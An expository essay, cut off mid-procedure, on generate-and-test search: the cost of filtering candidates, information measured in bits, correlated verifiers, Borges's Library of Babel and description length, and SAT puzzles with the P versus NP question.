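# Generating answers and checking them: what filtering costs, and what brute-force enumeration can and cannot find

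## What it costs to produce an answer and to recognise one

One way to answer a question is to list possible answers and keep the right ones. Computer scientists call this generate and test, or brute-force search when the list covers every possibility. Producing the list can be easy even when nobody knows the answer. Given enough time, a short program can print every text of up to a million characters, including a proof of any theorem that has one within that length. The output will also include every faulty proof within that length, so it is useful only to a reader who can tell which proofs are valid.

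The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, seriously proposed the idea as a way to build machines that solve problems beyond their designers. He started from the claim that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". His example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has thirteen symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 letters and signs, the equation is one of 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are read as a code, the equation appears over a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might also write it, but would just as readily write cos²x + sin²x = 2. With some mathematical experience, the child stops writing the wrong versions, and so becomes less productive but more selective. Ashby planned to pass the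 output of a random source through a device that selects from it.

A candidate is an output proposed as an answer, whether right or wrong. The generator is whatever produces candidates, such as a program that lists all strings, a person, or a language model (a system trained on text to produce more text). A filter is any procedure that accepts or rejects candidates, and it may make mistakes. A learned filter is one produced by training a model on data, such as a language model asked whether an answer is right.

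An exact checker is a filter that never errs on the property it tests. Such checkers are rare. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) finds sound checkers that need little computation only in formally grounded domains: proof checking, code execution and the rules of games. Even an exact checker establishes only the property it tests. Running a program on ten test cases shows whether it passes those ten, but not whether it would pass an eleventh.

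### The price of a correct answer

Let p be the density, the fraction of candidates that are correct. Let t be the true-positive rate, the fraction of correct candidates that the filter accepts, and f the false-positive rate, the fraction of wrong candidates that it accepts. Producing one candidate costs g and checking it costs v.

Out of many candidates, a fraction p t are both correct and accepted. The generator therefore has to produce 1/(p t) candidates, on average, for each correct acceptance, at a cost of

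(g + v) / (p t).

Among those candidates are (1 − p)/(p t) wrong ones, and the filter lets through a fraction f of them. So each correct acceptance brings with it

f (1 − p) / (p t)

wrong acceptances. Both formulas hold for independent draws and for a complete pass through a finite list. Someone with an exact checker and a list without repeats can stop at the first hit, which on average comes halfway down, but a factor of two rarely rescues a brute-force search.

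The main difficulty is that p, the chance that a candidate is correct, can be tiny. For Ashby's equation, with one correct string among 2⁷³, it is about one in ten thousand billion billion. A generator that raises p lowers both figures. Reducing the effort of generating each candidate helps only until v, the effort of checking it, dominates the sum. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical treatment of discovery by AI, describes how verification becomes the limit on discovery when checking takes far more effort than generating. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives an everyday example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

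The formulas leave out the work of making the filter. Wei points out that an answer key or a good set of test cases makes checking nearly effortless, but someone has to prepare it beforehand. If the preparation takes an amount of work B and the filter then serves m questions, it adds B/m to the work for each question. For a single question, preparing the filter may only move the work from after the listing to before it.

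Producing more candidates does not change the share of accepted answers that are correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) writes the chance of getting a correct accepted answer after N candidates as a product of two factors. The first is the chance that the filter accepts anything, which approaches 1 as N grows. The second is the precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct, which equals p t / (p t + (1 − p) f) and does not depend on N.

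In practice p also differs from question to question, which makes it riskier to keep trying. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, 2024) built a small model of this with numbers from a language model's attempts at short programming tasks. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% are hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct attempt and a quarter of the wrong ones, so an accepted attempt is right about 96% of the time on an easy task but about 37% of the time on a hard one. A single rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to about 83%. The longer someone keeps trying, therefore, the less likely an eventual accepted answer is to be correct. If accepting a wrong answer does about as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the best number of attempts in this model is three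 or fewer, even when computing is free.

### Filters measured in bits

The arithmetic gets easier with odds, the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. Before the check the odds are p/(1 − p). After an acceptance they are p t / ((1 − p) f), so

odds after acceptance = odds before × t/f.

One bit of selection halves the set of candidates, so picking one of N equally likely candidates takes log₂ N bits. In Ashby's example, a man who knows two plumbers decides to telephone Green, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits because the set is larger. (Description length, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, does not require candidates to be equally likely.) On the same scale, a filter that accepts a candidate supplies log₂(t/f) bits, which is at most log₂(1/f) because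 t cannot exceed 1.

Suppose we know only that an answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Listing all thousand numbers is effortless and guarantees that the answer is on the list, but it supplies none of the roughly 10 bits (log₂ 1000) needed to choose it. A filter that always keeps the right number (t = 1) and keeps a tenth of the wrong ones (f = 0.1) supplies 3.3 bits. About 100 wrong numbers remain, so a random pick is right about one time in a hundred, which is ten times better than before filtering but still useless to most people who want the answer.

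*How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, works through a larger case. A lottery has 131,115,985 possible tickets. A box always beeps for the winning ticket and beeps for a quarter of the losing ones, so each box provides 2 bits of evidence. After one box, 32,778,996 losing tickets remain on average, and after a second, independent box, 8,194,749. A losing ticket has less than one chance in a million of passing ten boxes, but there are so many losing tickets that about 125 will pass (the essay rounds the figure to 131). With fourteen boxes, or 28 bits, the odds that an accepted ticket is the winner are still only 2 to 1, and it takes 34 bits to reach 128 to 1. Whether a false-positive rate is low enough therefore depends on how many wrong candidates are tested.

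Getting ten bits of information can take more than ten checks, depending on which questions are allowed. Someone who can ask "is it above 499?" can halve the range each time and find a number from 0 to 999 in ten questions. If they can only ask "is it 0?", "is it 1?" and so on, they will probably need hundreds, because a "no" at the start provides only about 0.0014 bits. Ashby made this point about accept-and-reject signals in general. For N candidates, the minimum time grows with log N, the time it takes to write the answer in binary. Testing candidates one by one usually takes far longer because "reject" is much more likely than "accept".

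He thought the most powerful remedy was to test parts. If a check can confirm each digit of the three-digit answer separately, thirty checks are enough instead of a thousand. In his own example, an answer has a thousand components with a hundred possible values each. Testing the components separately takes 100,000 trials, a little over a day at one per second, whereas testing whole combinations takes 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, too many to finish at any speed.

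### Checking the same candidate again

Three checks that supply 3.3 bits each supply about 10 bits together if their errors are independent, meaning that a wrong number that passes the first check is no more likely than any other wrong number to pass the second. If all the checks make the same errors, the checks after the first add no information.

| Checks passed | Bits, independent errors | Wrong numbers left, independent errors | Wrong numbers left, shared errors |
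|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 1 | 3.3 | about 100 | about 100 |
| 2 | 6.6 | about 10 | about 100 |
| 3 | 10.0 | about 1 | about 100 |
| 4 | 13.3 | about 0.1 | about 100 |

Suppose the filter accepts any number with the right last digit. Running it a second time leaves the same 99 wrong numbers. Adding a filter that checks the first digit cuts them to nine.

Real filters mostly lie between these extremes, and Han (2026) analyses such cases in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. In one synthetic case, half the candidates are correct, and each check accepts all of the correct ones and an average of 30% of the wrong ones. Some wrong candidates are more deceptive than others, so two verdicts on the same wrong candidate have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 99.9994% of the candidates that passed ten in a row would be correct. The true figure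 is 98.2%, so assuming independence understates the failure rate by a factor of about 3,000. This happens because the wrong candidates that reach the tenth check are the ones that tend to fool this sort of check.

Han also shows that if a share b of the wrong candidates always passes, no number of checks can supply more than log₂(1/b) bits in total. For example, if ten of the 999 wrong numbers always pass, the limit is 6.6 bits, and the checks will always leave at least eleven candidates, including the right answer.

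Reliability can eventually fall with repeated checking, rather than just plateau, when the checks sometimes reject correct candidates too. Han gives a case where a check accepts 67% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones on average. The first check helps. But some wrong candidates pass nearly every time and few correct ones do, so enough further checks drive the reliability of the surviving candidates towards zero. He advises spending money on a different kind of check, such as another family of models or another source of evidence, before repeating the existing one.

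### Missing information and missing computing time

A search can fail for want of information or for want of computing time, and money spent on one does little for the other.

Someone has forgotten the password to an encrypted file. It had eight characters picked at random from the 62 letters and digits, so there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ candidates, or 48 bits. In one sense the owner lacks no information, because the file is an exact checker that opens for the right password and, for practical purposes, no other. Trying the whole list takes just under seven years at a million tries a second, or two and a half days at a billion. The mathematician John D. Cook describes a more extreme case in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. The product of two 1000-digit primes determines both primes, and checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible.

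Suppose a village register burned two centuries ago, and a historian wants to know which of two brothers was the elder. Only one bit of information is missing. Listing the two possible answers takes no time, but nothing at hand favours either. A faster computer wouldn't help, but a letter found in an attic might settle the matter in a minute. The difficulty is in getting evidence, and if none survives, no amount of money or computing can answer the question. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) makes a related distinction between false claims that are easy to catch, because they break the rules of arithmetic or contradict well-indexed facts, and those that take essentially the same expertise to catch as it would take to produce the correct answer. In the brothers' case, anyone able to recognise the right answer could have given it without the list.

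### Coverage, and two meanings of one gap

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one candidate in the sample is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Large Language Monkeys* for language models that try each problem many times. For a single problem with density p, the chance that N independent draws include a correct one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A thousand random guesses at a number from 0 to 999 include the right one with probability 63%, and five thousand with probability above 99%. Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives every sequence a non-zero probability reaches perfect coverage with unlimited samples. High coverage is therefore weak evidence of ability unless we also know how many candidates were drawn and what could pick out the correct ones.

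Writers use the term "generation-verification gap" for different quantities. It can mean the difference between how long an answer takes to find and how long it takes to check. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, suggest one way to understand this asymmetry: producing an answer involves searching a vast space of possible answers, and evaluating one does not. The term can also compare how often, or how well, a model succeeds at each task, and papers that use it this way differ on whether a large gap is good. Motwani and colleagues subtract the quality of a model's single draw from the quality of the draw it selects out of several, so a large gap means a good filter. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, subtract the success rate after selection from coverage, so a large gap means a poor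 filter.

Suppose a model is right on 40% of problems at the first try and on 55% when it picks from its own sample, and that coverage is 80%. The gap is 15 points by the first definition (55 minus 40) and 25 points by the second (80 minus 55). A better filter would raise the 55% figure, widening the first gap and narrowing the second.

Many systems score all candidates and keep the top one, which leads to the same kind of loss. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, selecting from 4,096 candidates using a score with a 0.5 correlation to true quality captured 50.2% of the gain from using a perfect score. In the theory behind the simulation, this share is one half for any number of candidates.

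Searching for the forgotten password takes seven years of computing time, while checking one candidate takes a fraction of a second. Coverage and success are equal, because trying each candidate on the file identifies the right one whenever it is on the list. The question about the two brothers needs no search, because they are the only two candidates. Coverage is therefore 100%, but a historian with no evidence to choose between them will be right half the time.

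## The library of all possible books: finding a text costs as much as writing it

The best-known description of a complete list of candidates is Jorge Luis Borges's short story *The Library of Babel* (1941), which imagines a universe of hexagonal rooms whose shelves hold one copy of every possible book in a single format. Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters to a line, which makes 1,312,000 characters. The books use 25 symbols: 22 letters, the comma, the full stop and the space. The library therefore holds 25^1,312,000 books, or about 10^1,834,097.

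The shelves hold everything that anyone could write in those symbols. Borges's narrator mentions a detailed history of the future, the library's true catalogue, thousands of false catalogues, proofs that the false catalogues are false, and a proof that the true one is false. About 31.5 million books differ from any given book in exactly one character, because each of its 1,312,000 characters could be any of 24 others. The narrator's figure of several hundred thousand books that differ by a letter or a comma is too low. A reader who found a flawless history of a war could not tell it from the versions with one wrong letter in a general's name.

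The librarians try most of the obvious ways to search. Some walk the galleries and leaf through whatever is nearest, while others throw dice, hoping to compose the good books themselves. A sect of Purifiers throws out useless volumes, but the library is so large that the losses make no difference. Others look for an index, and someone suggests finding book A by first consulting a book B that gives A's position, finding B by first consulting a book C, and so on. Whether this could help depends on how briefly a book's position can be written.

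### Quine's two volumes

The philosopher W. V. Quine, in *Quiddities* (1989), showed how to shrink the library without losing any text. *The Artifice of Babel*, an essay on the blog Inframethodology, goes through the reduction. If all the books are in Morse code, there are only 2^1,312,000 of them. Each holds less, but a text that doesn't fit in one volume continues in another. Cutting the volumes in half and discarding duplicates leaves 2^656,000. The cutting can continue down to single pages, single lines, and strips of 17 signs, of which there are only 131,072. Quine, who calls the universal library "a mere inflation of the miracle of binary notation", ends with two volumes, one containing a dot and the other a dash.

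Readers of the smaller libraries have to fetch more volumes, in the right order. The table shows how much work it takes to assemble one of Borges's books, assuming a simplified code with exactly five signs for each character.

| Library | Bits to pick one volume | Volumes to fetch | Bits in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borges's books | 6.09 million | 1 | 6.09 million |
| Books in two signs | 1,312,000 | 5 | 6.56 million |
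| Half-books in two signs | 656,000 | 10 | 6.56 million |
| Pages of 3,200 signs | 3,200 | 2,050 | 6.56 million |
| Lines of 80 signs | 80 | 82,000 | 6.56 million |
| Strips of 17 signs | 17 | 385,883 | 6.56 million |
| One dot and one dash | 1 | 6,560,000 | 6.56 million |

The total rises a little after the first row because five signs have 32 combinations and the code uses only 25. A smaller library takes up less shelf space, but the reader still needs the same amount of information to get a particular text. With only two volumes, the list of which volume to fetch at each step is the text itself, written in code.

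### A website that computes its pages

Jonathan Basile, an American writer and programmer, has built an online version of the library. His site, libraryofbabel.info, offers every possible page of 3,200 characters in 29 symbols (26 letters, the space, the comma and the full stop), which makes 29³²⁰⁰ pages, or about 10⁴⁶⁸⁰. In the first version, he generated random texts, stored them on disk and searched by reading through them. But according to Smithsonian Magazine's *This Digital Library Contains Every Phrase That Could Ever Be Uttered*, a full library would need more storage than would fit in the universe. The present version stores no pages and instead computes each one from its address when a visitor asks for it.

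An ordinary random number generator, started from the page's location, would also have produced the same page there every time. Basile wanted visitors to be able to search for a text as well, so he needed a calculation that could also run backwards, from the page to its address. One early attempt involved division, but rounding lost a little information at each step, which made the calculation irreversible. His final method uses only reversible operations on numbers of about 16,000 bits.

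*How It Works*, the explanatory page of a separate program that imitates the site, describes one way to do this. The program reads the page's 3,200 characters as a large number in base 29, adds the wall, shelf, volume and page, scrambles the result reversibly, and writes it in base 36 as the name of a hexagon. The address is therefore the page itself in a simple cipher, and because a page contains about 15,546 bits, the address needs about 3,000 letters and digits. On Basile's own site, the name of a hexagon can run to 3,260 characters, more than the page contains.

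A visitor who types in a full page of prose gets its address at once, but has already supplied all 15,546 bits of the page by typing it. Someone who types a phrase of 20 characters supplies about 97 bits, and the program fills the rest of the page with arbitrary letters. Basile writes, "One can find only text one has already written". The alternative is to browse, but he estimates that 5,000 visitors each looking at a hundred pages a day would need 10⁴⁶⁷¹ years to see every page.

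### Why a better address system would not help

No addressing scheme can give every book a short address, because there are too few short addresses. In binary, there is one empty address, two addresses of one bit, four of two bits, and so on, which makes 2ᵏ − 1 addresses shorter than k bits. Borges's library has about 2^6,092,739 books, so fewer than one in a million can have an address more than 20 bits shorter than 6,092,739 bits. Even if the shortest addresses are used first, the average address is only about two bits shorter than that. More generally, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) shows that for N equally likely messages, the best code in which each codeword marks its own end averages between log₂ N and log₂ N + 1 bits per message.

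An address in Borges's library is therefore about 6.1 million bits long on average, the same as a book. An index would not help, because writing the position of book A in the library's 25 symbols would usually fill another book, B, which is as hard to find as A.

### Description length

A few books do have very short descriptions. The narrator's father once saw a book that consisted of the letters MCV repeated from the first line to the last. A program of a few dozen characters could print it.

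The description length of a text x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, because a program in one language can run in another with a fixed-length translator in front of it. No program can compute K(x) for every x, but the length of a compressed copy of x plus the length of the program that decompresses it gives an upper bound.

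The constant matters if we are free to invent languages. Borges's narrator argues that the library contains no real nonsense, since even "dhcmrlchtdj" has some terrible meaning in one of its secret languages. We could declare that these eleven letters stand for the whole of *Hamlet* in some language. But that language's dictionary would have to contain *Hamlet*, and we would have to include the dictionary when measuring the length of the description.

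Description length is a property of a single text, whereas the bits of selection in the previous section depend on a set of candidates. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that the two can differ greatly. If a sender can send only one of two messages, a single bit tells the receiver which it is, even though both messages may be novels with description lengths of millions of bits. One bit is enough only because the receiver already has both novels.

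### What a filter has to contain

Now suppose that we list all possible texts in a standard order, with shorter ones first and texts of equal length in alphabetical order, and pass them through a filter F. Assume that F is computable, meaning that it is a program that accepts or rejects any text after a finite time. Let x be the first text that it accepts, and let K(F) be the length of the shortest program that does what F does. Then

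K(x) ≤ K(F) + c,

where c is a constant that depends on neither F nor x. The proof consists of writing a program that prints x.

1. Take the shortest program for F. It has K(F) bits.
2. Put a second piece of program in front of it, which generates all texts in the standard order, runs F on each, prints the first one that F accepts, and halts.
3. This second piece is the same for every filter, so it has a fixed length, c.
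4. The two pieces together print x, and they have K(F) + c bits. The shortest program that prints x can't be longer than this one.

(The second piece needs to know where the code for F ends. The usual definition of K takes care of this by allowing only programs that mark their own end.)

Rearranging the inequality gives K(F) ≥ K(x) − c. A filter that picks out x in this way must therefore contain essentially all the information in x, so building it amounts to writing x. For a typical book in Borges's library, that information is about 6.1 million bits.

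Most filters accept more than one text. If F accepts m books of Borges's format, and x is one of them, then

K(x) ≤ K(F) + log₂ m + c′,

with log₂ m rounded up and c′ another constant. This time the program runs F on every book of the format, makes a list of the m that pass, and prints the one at a given position. Writing down the position takes log₂ m bits. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, describe this as specifying x in two steps, first the set and then the place of x within it. Whatever information the filter lacks, someone has to supply by choosing among the accepted texts. If a filter of one million bits accepts a typical book from the library, it must also accept about 2^5,090,000 others.

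Programmers often identify a file by its fingerprint, a 256-bit code calculated from its contents. If the world has a hundred million published books, the chance that any two share a code is negligible, so this short code can pick out a whole novel from all the rest. In Borges's library, about 2^6,092,483 books would share that code, and the first one found would almost certainly be gibberish. The fingerprint works for published books because authors and publishers have already cut the possibilities down to a hundred million, and choosing one of those takes only 27 bits.

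The forgotten password in the previous section is also only an apparent counterexample, because the short program that tests passwords needs the encrypted file, which counts as part of the filter. The same goes for a telephone directory or the result of an experiment that a filter consults. Any bits missing from the program must come from an outside source like these.

### Long proofs from short filters

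A short filter can still find a long text. For example, the filter "is a valid proof of statement S" consists of a proof-checking program and S. Suppose together they take up 100,000 bits. The first valid proof in the standard listing could be ten million characters long, but by the inequality its description length is at most 100,000 bits plus a constant, because "the first valid proof of S" describes it completely. Proof checkers for languages such as Lean, in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check, are filters of this kind.

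So someone who has the checker and the statement already has all the information needed to find a proof, if one exists, but lacks the time. If none exists, the search never ends. With 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 characters. A computer that checked a billion billion of them a second would need about 10¹⁹⁸² seconds to check them all. Description length doesn't include a program's running time, so it can't be used to distinguish a proof that a computer could find in an afternoon from one that no computer will ever reach by listing. Universal search, which runs all possible programs side by side, reduces the time in some cases.

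The inequality also applies only to the first text that the filter accepts. For proofs, that is the shortest one, but a mathematician may prefer one that is easy to follow. If the filter accepts many proofs, picking out the clear one takes extra bits.

Logic alone doesn't determine which reports of events in the world are true. The library contains what Borges calls "the true story of your death", but to pick it out, a filter would need a record of the events, or some evidence from which to infer them.

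### A filter for fluent English

A language model can filter out gibberish. To see how much this achieves, consider texts of 1,000 characters written in 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. There are 27¹⁰⁰⁰ such texts, so specifying one takes about 4,755 bits.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, found a way to estimate how many of these texts are fluent English. For *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he asked people to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, telling them the right answer before they went on. In one passage, his subject guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly on the first try. The easier a character is to predict, the fewer bits it adds. Shannon also calculated how many bits a character adds for a guesser who knows only simple statistics of English. The last column of the table applies his figures to a text of 1,000 characters.

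| What the guesser uses | Bits per character | Texts of 1,000 characters left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.76 | 2⁴⁷⁵⁵ |
| How common each letter is | 4.03 | about 2⁴⁰³⁰ |
| Pairs of letters | 3.32 | about 2³³²⁰ |
| Groups of three letters | 3.1 | about 2³¹⁰⁰ |
| How common each word is | 2.14 | about 2²¹⁴⁰ |
| A human reader's knowledge and about 100 preceding characters | 0.6 to 1.3 | 2⁶⁰⁰ to 2¹³⁰⁰ |

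A filter that uses only local statistics lets a lot of nonsense through. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) reprints a sample that Shannon made by choosing each word based on how often it follows the previous one. It begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Each pair of adjacent words is plausible, but the sample as a whole has no coherent meaning.

Shannon's overall estimate was about one bit per character, and recent measurements with language models agree with it. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to predict 925 stories from Reddit and measured 2.56 nats per token. A token is a word or part of a word, and a nat is about 1.44 bits, so at three to four characters per token this is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner,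 Smith and Bialek, 2025) tested four smaller models on web pages, and its results were also within Shannon's bounds when the models had 100 characters of context. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) used the same 27 symbols and a statistical method that involves no language model. Its estimates are a little lower, at 0.77 bits per character for human prose and 0.74 for text by GPT-5.

A good model assigns an ordinary text of 1,000 characters a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or one bit per character. A filter that accepts every text at least that probable can pass at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts, because the probabilities of all texts add up to 1. The number can't be far below that, because ordinary texts together account for most of the total probability.

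This filter supplies about 3,755 of the 4,755 bits needed to pick out one text. But that still leaves about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, texts, including accurate reports, mistaken ones, and lies.

"Thomas was the elder" and "Edmund was the elder" are equally good sentences about the two brothers from the previous section, whose birth records burned. If a passage about their village makes 40 independent claims like this, each of which could go either way, there are 2⁴⁰ possible versions of it, over a trillion. All are about equally fluent, but only one is right in every detail. A filter for fluency would accept the true version and the false ones at the same rate, so fluency provides 0 bits of information for choosing between them.

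A stricter standard of fluency doesn't change this. If a better model of English style reduced the number of bits needed to specify a passage from 1,000 to 800, it would reject clumsy true passages along with clumsy false ones. Longer passages add a constraint because their parts have to fit together. Scheibner and colleagues found that the number of bits needed for each further character keeps falling slowly until the model has about 10,000 characters of context. Once a text has said that Thomas was the elder, it becomes less likely to say later that Edmund inherited as the firstborn. But this only rules out texts that contradict themselves, and a consistent false account of the brothers passes as easily as a consistent true one.

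Using the model to write texts instead of filtering a list saves an enormous amount of time, because the model produces fluent English directly and nobody has to go through 2⁴⁷⁵⁵ candidates. The remaining 1,000 bits still need a source. If the model picks its words at random according to their probabilities, most of those bits come from a random number generator, which has no connection with the brothers.

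A trained model can contain more than a sense of fluent English, however, and the filter inequality allows much more. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the small models that Scheibner and colleagues used, has 1.23 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up nearly 20 billion bits, as much as 3,200 of Borges's books. A model of that size could store many facts and give a lower probability to sentences that contradict them, depending on what it learned about truth in training. It could not have learned the facts about the brothers, because their records burned before anyone copied them.

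## Logic puzzles: when checking is easy, and when a checker becomes a generator

Unlike the question about the two brothers, a logic puzzle includes all the information needed to solve it, so the solver needs only time.

The standard example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Given a formula made of true/false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", is there an assignment of values that makes the formula true? Suppose a host wants to invite Ann, Ben, Cora and Dan, subject to six conditions:

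1. At least one of Ann, Ben and Cora comes.
2. Ann comes only if Cora comes.
3. Cora comes only if Ben comes.
4. Ben comes only if Dan comes.
5. Ann and Dan do not both come.
6. Ben, Cora and Dan do not all come.

If a stands for "Ann comes" and so on, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the puzzle becomes

(a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬b ∨ d) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬d) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d).

Each bracket is a clause. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible guest lists, and we could test them all, but reasoning is quicker. If Ann comes, Cora must come (condition 2), then Ben (3), then Dan (4), which breaks condition 5. So Ann can't come, which rules out eight lists. If Cora comes, Ben and Dan must come too, which breaks condition 6. With Ann and Cora out, Ben must come (1), and so must Dan (4). The only solution is Ben and Dan, and anyone can check it by reading through the six conditions.

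### P, NP and certificates

P is the class of yes/no problems that some program solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, extra information that lets a checker confirm the answer. The certificate's length and the checker's running time must both be polynomial in n, and when the answer is "no", the checker must reject every proposed certificate. For SAT, a satisfying assignment can serve as the certificate, and it takes one bit per variable.

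NP problems are easy to check by definition, but the definition leaves open how hard they are to solve. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Some kinds of SAT are in P, such as formulas with at most two variables in each clause. The P versus NP question is whether every problem with a fast check also has a fast solution.

Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. The certificate is a list of 300 names, and the checker looks up 44,850 pairs. But three billion users can form more than 10²²²⁸ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. This problem and SAT are both NP-complete, which means a fast method for either would give a fast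 method for every problem in NP. Fortnow puts the number of NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands.

A formal proof is also a certificate. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if P equals NP, a program could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. But a polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use. One that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would need about 10¹³⁰ steps for 20 variables, while listing all the assignments takes about a million. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who says that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. Conversely, even if P differs from NP, ordinary programs could still solve nearly all the cases that people care about.

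### Where the question stands

As of early December 2026, nobody has published a proof that P and NP are equal or that they differ. Most computer scientists think they differ, but disagree about how soon a proof might come. Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity, does not expect one in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof that they differ would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, and he sees no good approach to that. One of his readers objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that people eventually proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, even though it also required ruling out every possible denser arrangement.

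In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he now feels "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. He was reacting to a run of results that included two proofs, published by Anthropic and OpenAI on 23 November, of a related conjecture called VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture concerns the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers, which is the sum of the products of every set of n entries with one from each row and each column. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that any circuit that computes the permanent by addition and multiplication needs more than polynomially many operations.

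Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded this conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. But the proofs cover only circuits that add and multiply, while P ≠ NP is about all programs. The number of operations they show to be necessary is also far below the roughly 2ⁿ that the best known method uses. They make a proof of P ≠ NP look less remote, but they aren't part of one.

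### A filter that judges only complete assignments

Suppose the solver can't see the formula and has only a filter that accepts or rejects complete assignments. Computer scientists call a filter used this way a black box. With n variables, the solver may need all 2ⁿ queries to learn whether a solution exists. Even after the filter has rejected every assignment but one, the last assignment could be the formula's only solution, or the formula could have no solution, so the solver has to test that assignment to find out.

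For 20 variables, this takes up to 1,048,576 queries, or about a second at a million queries per second. For 60 variables, it takes up to about 36,500 years at the same rate. If s of the assignments work and the solver tries assignments in random order, it finds the first solution after about 2ⁿ/(s + 1) queries on average, so a puzzle with many solutions can be easy even with a black-box checker.

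A program can quickly list and test a million candidates, but a language model reasoning in words would take very long to do so. *PEA* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) therefore had models write programs to do this. This raised accuracy by about 50% on average across SAT, planning problems and an arithmetic game.

A solver who can read the formula doesn't have to try every possibility. In the guest puzzle, tracing the consequences of "Ann comes" eliminated eight lists without testing any of them. The best practical SAT programs work similarly. They guess a value, follow its consequences until a clause fails, record the cause of the failure as a new clause, and back up. According to Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), people now rarely run into a problem they can't solve unless they look for hard ones.

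It is much less clear how far reading the formula helps in the worst case. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, recalls an early dispute. In the 1950s, the Russian mathematician Sergey Yablonsky believed he had shown that a problem of this sort requires exponential time. Andrei Kolmogorov objected that the proof considered only one type of algorithm. Levin also describes results from 1969 and 1975 showing that exponential time is required when the problem includes a suitable black box. But Baker, Gill and Solovay, who proved the 1975 result, also constructed black boxes that make P and NP equal, so an argument that works with any black box can't settle whether P equals NP.

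Many researchers used to assume that even the best algorithm takes exponential time. According to the exponential time hypothesis, which dates from 1999, there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT, in which each clause has three variables, needs about 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the total number of variables. Wang and colleagues cited the hypothesis when they suggested that listing every candidate might be about as good as any other method.

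In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the model's algorithm, which solves 3-SAT and counts the solutions in time whose main factor is 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n). As n grows, that exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, but extremely slowly. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's settings that it is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. Brute force is therefore not the best possible method in principle, but the new algorithm won't shorten any search that someone could actually run.

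### A filter that judges beginnings

Now suppose that the filter can say whether a partial assignment has any completion that satisfies the formula. The solver can then build a solution one variable at a time:

1. Ask whether the empty beginning can be completed. If not, there is no solution, so stop.
2. Add "true" for the next variable and ask again. If the answer is yes, keep it. If the answer is no, change it to "false" without asking.
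3. Repeat step 2 until every variable has a value.

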